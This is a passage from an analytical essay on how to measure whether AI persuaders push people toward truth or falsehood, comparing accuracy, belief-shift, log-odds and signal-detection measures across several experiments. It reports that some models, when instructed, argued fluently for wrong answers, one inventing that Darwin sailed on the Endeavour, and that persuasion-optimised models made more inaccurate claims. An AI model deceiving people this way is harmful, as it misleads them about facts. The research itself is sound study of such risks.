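These results help show whether truth persuades better than falsehood only to the extent that the theories are false, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some may be true. They let participants choose the theories and told the screening model to accept loosely related ideas, such as sightings of mythical animals. No one checked each theory against an answer key like the one Jones and colleagues had for their puzzles.

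A few true theories would not distort the comparison much. Suppose truth has a 10-point advantage and one theory in ten is true. The persuader arguing against the true theory is defending a falsehood, so that theory counts as −10 instead of +10, and the average over all ten theories is 8 points. Mislabelling of this kind shrinks a real truth advantage, but only a very large share of true theories would hide it completely.

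The choice of uncertain theories probably matters more. People don't describe a theory as uncertain if they already know how to refute it, so the experiment leaves out many of the falsehoods that are easiest to counter with the truth. It also leaves out true claims that sound like nonsense. The results apply to doubtful claims that a particular person finds about as likely as not, an important group but not a random sample of false claims.

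The effects also varied by topic. In Study 1, belief that 9/11 was an inside job rose by 19 points after arguments for it and fell by 26 after arguments against it. For theories about manipulated US elections, belief rose by 14 points or fell by 6. Only 43 people discussed 9/11 and 56 discussed elections, so the margins of error are far too wide to conclude that truth does better on subjects with more physical evidence.

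### What attitudes can show about truth

Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments, in which 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points on the 0–100 scale of agreement, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by 11.8 points.

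These numbers measure persuasive power well, and the control group makes them easier to interpret than the shifts in Costello and colleagues' experiments. But they don't measure whether truth persuades better than falsehood, because none of the positions, which the researchers balanced between left and right, counts as correct.

Hackenburg and colleagues could, however, check the factual claims the models made while trying to persuade people. They used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. The average claim scored 77, and 81% scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

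Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The most effective of eight strategies told the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had this instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

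The rest of the evidence suggests that persuasion depended on how many factual claims a model made rather than on whether they were false. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. They therefore made roughly six more inaccurate claims than average, but also about eleven more accurate ones. Across all the conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they took the total number of claims into account. Extra training in which models imitated successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points with no measurable loss of persuasiveness.

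They also told one model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the usual instruction to provide facts, and if anything slightly less so. This is only limited evidence that lying doesn't help, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions produced similar claims. A persuader that invented most of its evidence might do better or worse.

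More claims aren't always more persuasive, either. In *Just the Facts*, telling the model to be brief cut the number of claims per conversation from 26 to 18 without detectably weakening its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand think persuasion may depend on having the right counterevidence for the person's own reasons. Perhaps a long list of facts helps more on a political issue, where there are many considerations and no single piece of evidence is decisive.

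## How the same change of belief gives different results on the two measures

Comparing judge accuracy with belief shift requires a rule for how a belief turns into a choice. The simplest rule for a two-answer question is that the judge picks the answer she thinks more likely. If she gives the true answer probability p, she picks it when p is above 0.5 and the false answer when p is below 0.5.

Under this rule, an argument changes her answer only if it moves p across 0.5. For a group of judges:

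change in accuracy = share who cross 0.5 upward − share who cross 0.5 downward

The mean belief shift toward the truth is simply the average change in p.

A judge who moves from 49% to 51% counts fully toward the change in accuracy but contributes only 2 points to the average shift. One who moves from 51% to 99% contributes 48 points to the average shift and nothing to accuracy. The 50% threshold needs adjusting for questions with more than two answers, since a judge choosing among four might pick one she thinks only 30% likely.

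### Turning a choice and a confidence rating into a probability

Many experiments never ask for p directly. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments picked one of two answers and then set a slider from 0% to 100% to show how confident they were. If c is the slider setting written as a number from 0 to 1, the natural conversion is:

probability of the chosen answer = (1 + c) / 2

A judge with no confidence gives the chosen answer a 50% probability, and a fully confident judge gives it 100%. If the chosen answer is wrong, the true one gets the remaining probability, (1 − c) / 2, where c is the judge's confidence. Jones and colleagues use (1 − c) / 2 as the chance that a participant would switch answers without being persuaded. Participants' average confidence was 21% on the questions saved for the last conversation, so the researchers expected about 40% of participants to switch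 by chance.

They also score confidence from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the persuader's answer) and halve the changes, which gives the same result as converting to probabilities. Suppose the persuader argues for the right answer, and a judge who picked the wrong one with 20% confidence switches to the right one with 70% confidence. Her score rises from −20 to +70, a change of 90, or 45 after halving. Her probability for the right answer rises from 40% to 85%, also a change of 45 points.

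People may not use the slider this way. When Jones and colleagues tried out their questions on 90 students, average confidence was 64.3%, which converts to a probability of 82%, but the students were right only 47% of the time. They may have been overconfident, especially as the researchers wrote the questions to be hard. In that case, the conversion correctly describes their mistaken beliefs. But some students may have meant that they had a 64% chance of being right. Not everyone can have meant this, because a person who gives her own answer a 21% chance should pick the other one. Different people probably read the slider differently.

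The belief shift depends heavily on how the slider is read. Suppose a judge switches from the wrong answer to the right one and sets the slider to 60% both times. According to the conversion, her belief in the truth rose from 20% to 80%, a shift of 60 points. If she was using the slider as a plain probability, it rose from 40% to 60%, a shift of 20 points. Accuracy is the same under both readings because it doesn't depend on the slider.

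### Two groups of ten judges

Suppose ten judges read a debate, and all of them start out giving the true answer a 40% chance. Afterwards, six give it 52% and four give it 10%. None would have picked the true answer before the debate and six pick it now, so accuracy rises from 0 to 60%. But the six judges gain 12 points each, or 72 in total, while the other four lose 30 each, or 120 in total, so mean belief in the true answer falls by 4.8 points, from 40% to 35.2%.

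Now suppose that ten other judges start with 55% belief in the truth. Six fall to 48% and four rise to 95%. Only four are still right, so accuracy drops from 100% to 40%. But mean belief in the truth rises by 11.8 points, from 55% to 66.8%, because the four gains of 40 points outweigh the six losses of 7.

A researcher who counts correct answers would conclude that the first debate helped and the second did harm. One who averages beliefs or uses the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, would conclude the opposite.

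I chose these numbers to make the conflict as clear as possible.

The two measures can't give opposite results if every judge moves in the same direction, because a judge whose belief in the truth rises can't cross 0.5 downward. Opposite results require some judges to move toward the truth and others away from it, with many small moves across 0.5 in one direction and a few large moves in the other. Uneven moves do occur. In Costello and colleagues' first study, the average shifts for and against conspiracy theories were similar, but shifts of 40 points or more were twice as common against them (16% to 8%).

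The two measures are more closely related than the examples suggest. Judge accuracy uses a cut-off of 50%, because a judge choosing between two answers picks the one she thinks is more likely. Other decisions have different cut-offs: a person might make a small bet on an answer she thinks is 20% likely, but want to be 90% sure before having an operation. If a researcher measured how much the debate changed the share of judges whose belief in the true answer was above each cut-off from 0 to 100%, the average of those changes would equal the mean belief shift.

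In the first group, six more judges pass any cut-off between 40% and 52%, and four fewer pass any cut-off between 10% and 40%. Those ranges cover 12% and 30% of the scale, so the average change is 0.12 × 60 − 0.30 × 40 = −4.8 points. Judge accuracy uses only the cut-off at 50%. It is the better measure when people must pick one of two answers and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Mean belief is more useful when people may act on their belief in many different ways.

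### Points and log-odds

An average in points counts a move from 50% to 60% as twice as large as a move from 90% to 95%. But the second judge has halved her doubt, from one chance in ten of being wrong to one in twenty. The log-odds scale gives more weight to such changes:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are negative below 50%, 0 at 50% and positive above 50%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

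The log-odds scale follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim, p / (1 − p), by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence should add the same amount to everyone's log-odds. Evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true adds 0.69, which takes one judge from 50% to 67% and another from 90% to 95%. Measured in percentage points, the first judge seems far more open to persuasion, although both gave the evidence the same weight.

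The choice of scale can therefore reverse a truth advantage. Suppose a persuader defending a true answer raises belief in it from 90% to 95%, and a persuader defending a false answer raises belief in it from 50% to 60%. The false answer gains 5 percentage points more than the true one, but the true answer gains 0.34 more in log-odds. Log-odds better measure how strongly people responded to the evidence, while percentage points better measure how much their expectations changed.

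Log-odds are also infinite at the ends of a slider, so the researcher has to replace an answer of 100% with something slightly lower. The choice of replacement affects the result, because a rise from 50% to 99% adds 4.6 to the log-odds and a rise from 50% to 99.9% adds 6.9. Someone who drags a slider to the end probably has neither figure in mind. Log-odds don't settle the conflict in the ten-judge examples either. The first group's average still falls, by 0.43, and the second group's still rises, by 0.93, as they do in points.

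Jones and colleagues use log-odds differently, to measure the chance that a participant ends on the persuader's answer. They estimate that assistants that had given correct advice in earlier conversations had a persuasive effect of 3.53 in log-odds of success and 45.3 points of confidence. These numbers describe the same conversations in different units, so 45.3 is not a bigger effect than 3.53.

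### A prosecutor who plans for the threshold

A persuader can also exploit the threshold. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a courtroom judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without more evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. His best plan is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and points to guilt three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

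| | Investigation points to guilt | Investigation points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants in the first column are guilty. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she thinks each of them is 50% likely to be guilty and convicts them all. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them. The conviction rate rises from 0 to 60%, even though she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win.

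The judge's average belief in guilt is still 30%, since it is 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40. Bayes' rule guarantees that the average stays the same, because a judge who expected the evidence to raise her belief on average should have raised it already. A researcher measuring belief shift toward the prosecutor's position would find no average change, while one measuring his success rate would find a rise of 60 points.

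The prosecutor gains because the verdict changes only when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 50%. When the evidence lowers her belief from 30% to 0, he loses nothing, since she would have acquitted anyway. These drops offset the cases in which her belief rises just enough for her to convict. If the sentence rose in proportion to her belief in guilt, no investigation could increase the average sentence.

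She also gets closer to the truth by one measure but not the other. Her accuracy stays at 70%, because she now convicts 30 guilty people but also 30 innocent ones. Her mean belief in the true verdict, however, rises from 58% to 70%. Before the investigation, she gave the true verdict a 30% chance in the 30 guilty cases and a 70% chance in the 70 innocent ones, which averages to 58%. Afterwards, she gives it a 50% chance in 60 cases and a 100% chance in the other 40, which averages to 70%.

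The prosecutor also wins every case against guilty defendants but only 43% of cases against innocent ones. The success rate is therefore 57 percentage points higher when the prosecutor argues for the truth, but the judge's overall accuracy doesn't reflect any of this advantage.

The 60% figure depends on the judge convicting when guilt and innocence are equally likely. If she convicted only when guilt was slightly more likely than innocence, the prosecutor could design an investigation that pointed to guilt for 29 innocent defendants instead of 30. Her belief in guilt would then be 51% whenever the investigation pointed to guilt, and she would still convict 59 people.

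### Judges who do not follow Bayes' rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows exactly how the investigation produces its results and updates by Bayes' rule. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove that such a judge's belief in a true claim does not fall on average. Evidence raises her belief in a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false, so when the claim is true, she is more likely to see such evidence than she expected. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, her belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50% when the defendant is guilty, and her belief in innocence rises from 70% to an average of 79% when the defendant is innocent.

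The first group's mean belief in the truth fell by 4.8 points. With ten judges, that could happen by chance even if they all followed Bayes' rule. But if a large experiment found the same fall, the judges would almost certainly be misreading the evidence or how the persuader selected it. Judges can easily make this mistake in a persuasion experiment. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the advisor might be wrong, but did not tell them that it had instructions to argue for a particular answer, so a participant could reasonably have treated its confident explanation as better evidence than it was.

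The guarantee can fail for a claim that could be true in several ways. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely possibilities, two of which would make a claim true, so the judge's belief in it starts at 66.7%. When one of those two possibilities holds, her belief falls to 65.7% on average, although she makes no mistake. The claim that officials hid something about an event could also be true in several ways, so even a perfectly rational judge might, on average, believe it slightly less after judging when it is true.

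People don't generally update this neatly. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants departed further from Bayes' rule when evidence came as part of a story. They often changed their beliefs after signals that carried no information. With a story, more of them also fitted a pattern of returning to 50% after such signals. This matters for forced choices because a very small change in belief could decide which answer a judge at 50% picks.

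A persuader who knows how a judge misreads evidence can plan for that too. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes de Clippel and Zhang's framework for studying this. Under one of its updating rules, the judge multiplies the log-odds value of each piece of evidence by a constant. If the courtroom judge gives evidence half its proper weight, the original investigation raises her belief in guilt to only 40%, so she acquits everyone.

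The prosecutor wins convictions only if his investigation points to guilt for at most about 13 of the 70 innocent defendants. At that limit, the judge convicts about 43% of defendants and is right about 87% of the time, compared with 70% for the judge who updates perfectly. Her stubbornness makes the prosecutor provide better evidence only because he knows about it and can't lie, which is rarely true of the persuaders in these experiments.

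### When opponents become supporters

Attitudes have no true answer, but people can still move from opposing a policy to supporting it. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several groups of human persuaders on ten British policy issues. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. People rated their agreement on the usual 0–100 scale, and a control group discussed a non-political topic.

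| Human persuaders | Average shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate AI's overall lead on this measure at 16.5 percentage points (uncertainty range 12.9 to 20.1). This sounds much more impressive than a 4.6-point lead over the debaters.

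Part of the difference arises because the conversion figures cover only opponents. AI's lead in average shift was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of starting support and 3.7 among those at the 75th, so 8.7 is the fairer figure to compare with the 16.5 for conversions. The threshold between opposition and support can account for the rest. If opponents' final ratings were spread evenly over a 50-point range that included the threshold, each extra point of persuasion would carry 2% of them across it. An extra 8.7 points would then convert about 17%, so the conversion figures can be explained without assuming that AI has any special ability to win over opponents.

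Expressed as a ratio, AI's advantage over humans was smaller for conversions than for average shift. The share of opponents AI converted was 1.4 to 2 times the human shares, while its average shift of about 13 points was 1.6 to 2.7 times the human shifts. The conversion percentages include people who would have become supporters without any persuasion, which makes the conversion ratios look smaller. The gap in percentage points is less affected, because random assignment should make the share of such people about the same in every group.

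AI seems to have had the lead mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. As in the 2025 experiments on British politics, accuracy mattered little, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

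A yes-or-no measure can also make a difference look smaller. In a final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI and professional canvassers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers, but the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI. Most of AI's advantage came from larger donations, which a count of donors would not have measured.

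## Starting beliefs, control groups and the size of the truth advantage

A raw success rate also counts judges who held the persuader's answer all along. On most quiz questions, more people start out right than wrong, so persuaders who argue for the truth get credit for more judges they didn't persuade.

### A paid quiz with and without a persuader

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had some people take a quiz alone, so that successes the persuaders did not cause can be subtracted. (An earlier version appeared in May 2025 as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues.) They recruited 1,242 Americans, of whom 888 took the quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and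 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. For every question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so nearly every quiz taker encountered both kinds of persuasion. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. The 50 most persuasive people and the 75 most accurate quiz takers each earned a £10 bonus on top of the standard £5.

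The questions came from three sets of 18. Trivia questions asked whether a statement was true, for example whether Darwin made his scientific voyage on the Beagle. Illusion questions paired a real answer with an invented one, for example by asking whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer than it was that day. Persuaders saw the correct answers to the trivia and illusion questions, but for forecasts they saw only the trend over the previous two weeks. Claude was allowed to lie and did so fluently. It told one quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship, when the reverse is true.

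Claude succeeded 88.6% of the time when arguing for right answers and 45.7% when arguing for wrong ones. Human persuaders succeeded 85.1% and 35.4% of the time. By this measure, truth had an advantage of 43 points for Claude and 50 for people. But quiz takers working alone were right 70.2% of the time and wrong 29.8%, so persuaders who stayed silent would have had an advantage of about 40 points.

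Comparing accuracy with the solo group gives a very different result. When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers were right 82.4% of the time, 12.2 points above the solo group. When it argued for the wrong answer, they were right 55.1% of the time, 15.1 points below the solo group. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for right answers and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for wrong ones.

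The table shows Claude's results scored in four ways. Liu and colleagues report the effects in the first two rows. The other two rows and the last column are calculated from their group averages, so they don't account for differences between people or between questions.

| Measure | Claude argues for the right answer | Claude argues for the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 88.6% | 45.7% | +43 points |
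| Change in accuracy from the solo group | 12.2 points up | 15.1 points down | −2.9 points |
| Change as a share of the room to move | 41% | 22% | +19 points |
| Change in log-odds | +0.69 | −0.65 | close to 0 |

### Room to move

Solo answers were right 70.2% of the time, so Claude could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points but could lower it by up to 70.2. Its 12.2-point gain was 41% of the largest possible gain, and its 15.1-point loss was 22% of the largest possible loss. For human persuaders, the shares were 26% and 11%.

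Economists call this share the persuasion rate. It estimates what proportion of the people who would not otherwise have given the persuader's answer did so because of the message. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, describe it as leaving out "preaching to the converted". They point out that a message can have a small average effect because few people were left to persuade, or because it persuaded few of those who were. Persuaders need a different audience in the first case and a better message in the second.

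Jun and Lee also define a backward rate, which is the share of people who end up agreeing who would not have done so without the message. For Claude, this is 15% with right answers (12.2 out of 82.4) and 34% with wrong ones (15.1 out of 44.9). So about six in seven of the people who agreed with Claude when it was right would have given that answer anyway.

Both rates assume that nobody reacts against the message. If truthful arguments won over 14 people in every hundred but irritated two others into picking the wrong answer, accuracy would rise by only 12 points and the persuasion rate would look too low. Claude's rates of 41% and 22% are therefore minimums, and the true gap between them could be larger or smaller. A backlash large enough to close the gap seems unlikely, though. For false answers to match the 41%, Claude's arguments for them would have had to persuade about 29 people in every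 hundred to abandon the right answer while driving 14 others to adopt it. Only about 30 in every hundred would have been wrong to begin with, so nearly half of them would have had to turn against an adviser who agreed with them.

A more serious objection is that people who start out right may be harder to persuade because they know the answer, whereas many who start out wrong are guessing. Suppose people know 40 of every 100 answers and nobody can talk them out of those. They guess the other 60 and get half of them right, so they start out right 70% of the time. On these assumptions, Claude corrected 41% of the 30 wrong guesses but changed about 51% of the 30 right guesses to wrong ones, so falsehood persuaded better than truth.

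That model is too extreme, because Claude did talk some people out of the right answers to easy questions. Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 12 questions that over 90% of solo quiz takers got right. Comparing Claude's success rates with and without those questions implies that it persuaded people of the wrong answer on them roughly 30% of the time, when fewer than 10% would have chosen that answer on their own. The correct figure for false answers is probably between 22% and 51%. Group averages can't narrow that range much further, because the experimenters didn't ask quiz takers for an answer before the chat.

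### From gains and losses to overall accuracy

When persuaders argue for true and false answers equally often, the solo group's accuracy fixes what the gains and losses do to judge accuracy. Call the solo accuracy *a*, the gain from truthful persuasion *g* and the loss from deceptive persuasion *l*. Half the answers are then right at a rate of *a* + *g* and half at a rate of *a* − *l*:

accuracy with persuaders = ½(a + g) + ½(a − l) = a + ½(g − l)

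The change in overall accuracy is half the difference between the truthful gain and the deceptive loss. For Claude it is ½ × (12.2 − 15.1), or about −1.5 points, and for human persuaders it is zero. Overall accuracy therefore barely reflects Claude's influence, even though Claude changed about one answer in seven.

A fall of 1.5 points in overall accuracy is too small to be evidence against a truth advantage, since the margin of error is roughly 3 or 4 points either way, judging by how widely individual scores varied. Whether accuracy rose or fell also depends on which questions are included. Without the 12 very easy ones, truthful persuasion added 15.3 points and deceptive persuasion removed 10.9, so overall accuracy rose by about 2 points. Without the forecasting questions, the gain was about 14 points and the loss roughly 19, so overall accuracy fell by 2 or 3 points. Easy questions favour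 falsehood on this measure because truthful persuaders have almost no room to raise accuracy.

When Claude argues for the right answer, anyone who agrees with it is also right, so its success rate should equal accuracy. But its success rate was 88.6% and accuracy was only 82.4%. Most of the gap comes from the forecasting questions. Liu and colleagues counted persuasion on these as successful if the answer fitted the two-week trend the persuader had seen, but counted the answer as accurate only if it matched what later happened. The trend matched the outcome on 14 of the 18 questions. If people followed the trend equally often on all 18, the mismatch on the other four accounts for about 4 of the 6 points.

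Liu and colleagues don't explain the rest. On trivia and illusion questions alone, which have fixed answers, they report a success rate of 89.75% for human persuaders with right answers but an accuracy of 85.4%. With wrong answers, the success rate implies an accuracy of 71.8%, but they report 68.5%. Both gaps would make sense if about 5% of questions went unanswered and were counted as wrong for accuracy but left out of the success rate. This is a guess, and their definitions of both measures cover only answered questions. But it would matter for a difference as small as Claude's. If 2% of answers in the Claude group were missing and counted as wrong, and none were missing in the solo group, the fall of 1.5 points would disappear.

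### Telling true from false, and simply agreeing

A persuader can change people's answers by helping them recognise the truth or by making them more willing to agree with whatever it suggests. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies it to people sorting images into hazardous and safe. Calling a hazardous image hazardous is a hit, and calling a safe one hazardous is a false alarm. Someone who calls every image hazardous never misses a hazard but can't tell the two kinds apart. The usual measure of that ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

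d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A person who says "hazardous" equally often to both kinds of image has a d′ of 0, regardless of how often they say it.

In the quiz, agreeing with a right answer is a hit and agreeing with a wrong one is a false alarm. The accuracy figures with Claude give a hit rate of 82.4% and a false-alarm rate of 44.9%, so d′ is 0.93 − (−0.13), or about 1.06. To calculate d′ for the solo group, we can suppose a silent persuader who has right and wrong answers equally often. The quiz takers would agree with 70.2% of the right answers and 29.8% of the wrong ones, so d′ would be 0.53 − (−0.53), also about 1.06.

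The criterion c measures the general tendency to agree and is minus half the sum of the same two Z values. A negative c means a greater willingness to agree. The value is 0 for the solo group and about −0.40 with Claude. This is what we would expect if Claude had made people readier to accept its suggestions without changing how well they told true from false. The shift in c also accounts for the small loss of accuracy, because at a given d′ people are right most often when c is 0, and a c of −0.40 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points. Human persuaders produced a d′ of about 1.09 and a c of −0.23, so they had less influence but left people's judgment about as good.

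It would be unfair to compare raw success rates with the solo group's figure, because on the forecasting questions the success rates are based on the trend and the solo figure is based on the actual outcome. The raw rates would give Claude a d′ of about 1.3, apparently a clear improvement on the solo group.

The content of the arguments may have made a difference even if d′ is unchanged. People may have relied less on their own knowledge and more on how well Claude argued, and the two changes could have cancelled out. The calculation also assumes bell curves of equal width and pools people who differ a great deal. About a third of Claude's quiz takers got every truthfully argued question right, and Z(100%) is infinite. *Weighing votes* uses a standard fix that replaces a perfect score on n trials with (n − 0.5)/n. With five questions, 100% becomes 90%, so the correction has a large effect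 on that person's d′. Ten questions are too few to estimate one person's d′ well, though hundreds of people can give a decent group figure.

Warnings can have the opposite effect, making judges more sceptical without making them more discerning. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested messages meant to protect language models from misinformation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, three kinds of message, one of them unrelated, moved the criterion by about 0.3. They changed a standard measure of discrimination by less than 0.005, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. Judged only by accuracy on false claims, those messages would have seemed to bring a real improvement. Some other interventions improved discrimination, including a plain warning given to Google's Gemma-2-27B.

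### The follow-up with DeepSeek

Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. In it, 374 people took the quiz with the model and 185 took it alone. Finance and conspiracy questions replaced the forecasts, so every question had a known answer. The conspiracy set included true claims, such as tobacco companies hiding evidence that smoking kills, and false ones, such as a film studio staging the moon landings.

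The solo group was right 75.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for right answers (a gain of 8.3 points) and fell to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones (a loss of 17.5). By the formula above, overall accuracy fell by 4.6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance than Claude's 1.5. As a share of the largest possible change in each direction, the gain is still bigger than the loss, at 34% against 23%. But the shift in log-odds is now larger for false answers (0.80) than for true ones (0.51), and d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.17. DeepSeek, unlike Claude, seems to have left people somewhat worse at telling true from false.

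By raw success rates, DeepSeek appears to have a larger truth advantage than Claude. On trivia and illusion questions, DeepSeek succeeded 91.9% of the time with right answers and 34.7% with wrong ones, a gap of 57 points. Claude's gap on the same kinds of question was 54 points.

The measured truth advantage also depends on the length of the quiz. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question and DeepSeek's by 1.3, while neither changed detectably with right answers. By the tenth question, this had added about 14 points to Claude's raw truth advantage and 12 to DeepSeek's. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount a model after seeing it argue for something they knew was wrong. Human persuaders showed no such decline. A single-question experiment would have missed the decline and made falsehood look more persuasive.

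### Choosing a starting point

A solo control group is the simplest way to account for what people already know, and it works even when asking for an answer beforehand might influence the answer afterwards. The two groups should differ only in whether they hear a persuader. In the quiz, however, people working alone could move on after 20 seconds, while those with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question. If the extra time helped people think, it would have made the gain from truthful persuasion look larger and the loss from deceptive persuasion look smaller.

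A control group also doesn't settle which scale to use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a solo accuracy of around 70% left less room for improvement than for harm, and recommend questions that people get right about half the time. At a starting accuracy of 50%, gains and losses have equal room, so whichever is larger in percentage points is also larger as a share of the available room and as a change in log-odds. Every measure in the table then shows the same side ahead, as does a comparison of d′ before and after.

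Questions can differ widely in difficulty even when average accuracy is 50%. When Jones and colleagues tried out their puzzles, students were right about half the time on average, but only 19% got the canoe question right, compared with 88% for a question about a lottery. A persuader defending the right answer therefore has far more people to convert on the canoe question than on the lottery question.

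Jones and colleagues balanced the judges' starting beliefs as well as the questions. In the last conversation of their first experiment, the persuader always disagreed with the judge, so nobody could count as persuaded because they already agreed. A random draw decided whether the persuader would argue for the truth on a question the judge had got wrong or for a falsehood on one the judge had got right.

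This makes success rates much easier to interpret, but the two groups of conversations still tend to cover different questions. Questions like the canoe one come up more often with people who start out wrong, and questions like the lottery one with people who start out right. Truthful persuaders may therefore deal more often with common misconceptions. Comparing true and false arguments on the same question would help, as would comparing people who were equally confident.

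Choosing unsure judges deals with confidence directly. Jones and colleagues picked the question each participant was least sure about, either from those they had got right or from those they had got wrong. Costello and colleagues similarly limited their conspiracy experiments to people near the middle of the scale. Such judges can move either way, and few know the answer. But the results apply only to unsure people, and the truth advantage may depend on certainty. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate the advantage at about 1 point for people who start 50% confident and 17 points for those who start 90% confident.

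Recruiting people by their general outlook is a weaker form of control. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, both mainstream and sceptical judges started out right more often than wrong. Counting the switches in each direction was more useful. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Comparison with a solo group would have shown only the net change.

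Some of those switches would have happened without any argument, because people who are guessing may guess differently the second time. A control group that answered the same question twice, with an unrelated conversation in between, would show how many.

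## Experiments that record both outcomes from the same people

People who read Khan and colleagues' debates picked the right answer 88% of the time. In two of Costello and colleagues' three studies, a model moved people about as far toward conspiracy theories as away from them. Truth did better in the experiment that counted choices than in the two studies that measured belief, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the measure.

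The debate judges heard two persuaders who could attack each other's claims, while people in the conspiracy experiments heard only one. The debate questions had an answer key and concerned a story the judges hadn't read, so few judges had a view to defend. People in the conspiracy experiments chose theories they found partly credible. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine, whereas people discussing conspiracy theories had to trust the model's evidence. Access to evidence also varies among debate experiments. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no privileged information and relied on the debaters knowing more than the judges.

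The experiments also differ in their incentives. Liu and colleagues offered their most accurate quiz takers a bonus. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for right answers, and they think this may have made people less motivated to resist bad advice.

Any of these differences could matter more than the choice of measure. In the third of Jones and colleagues' four experiments, models shifted people's confidence 53 points toward the assigned answer when they argued against a person's first answer, and 8 points away from the assigned answer when they argued for the person's first answer. A researcher who studied only disagreements would report an effect more than twice as large as one who mixed the two cases equally.

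Researchers can avoid these problems by recording both outcomes in the same conversations. Rahman and colleagues did this in their COVID-19 experiment, where judges gave a true-or-false answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. The table compares the change in accuracy with the change in confidence toward the truth.

| Judges and format | Change in accuracy | Confidence shift toward the truth |
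|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, debate | +6.9 | +15.3 |
| Sceptical judges, debate | +7.0 | +14.6 |
| Sceptical judges, consultancy | +5.0 | +6.9 |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | −7.5 | −12.6 |

The two measures agree on the direction every time. They also nearly agree on the size if confidence in a right answer counts as positive and confidence in a wrong one as negative, as Rahman and colleagues' description suggests. That scale runs from −100 to +100, so we halve its shifts to compare them with accuracy, which gives +7.7, +7.3, +3.5 and −6.3.

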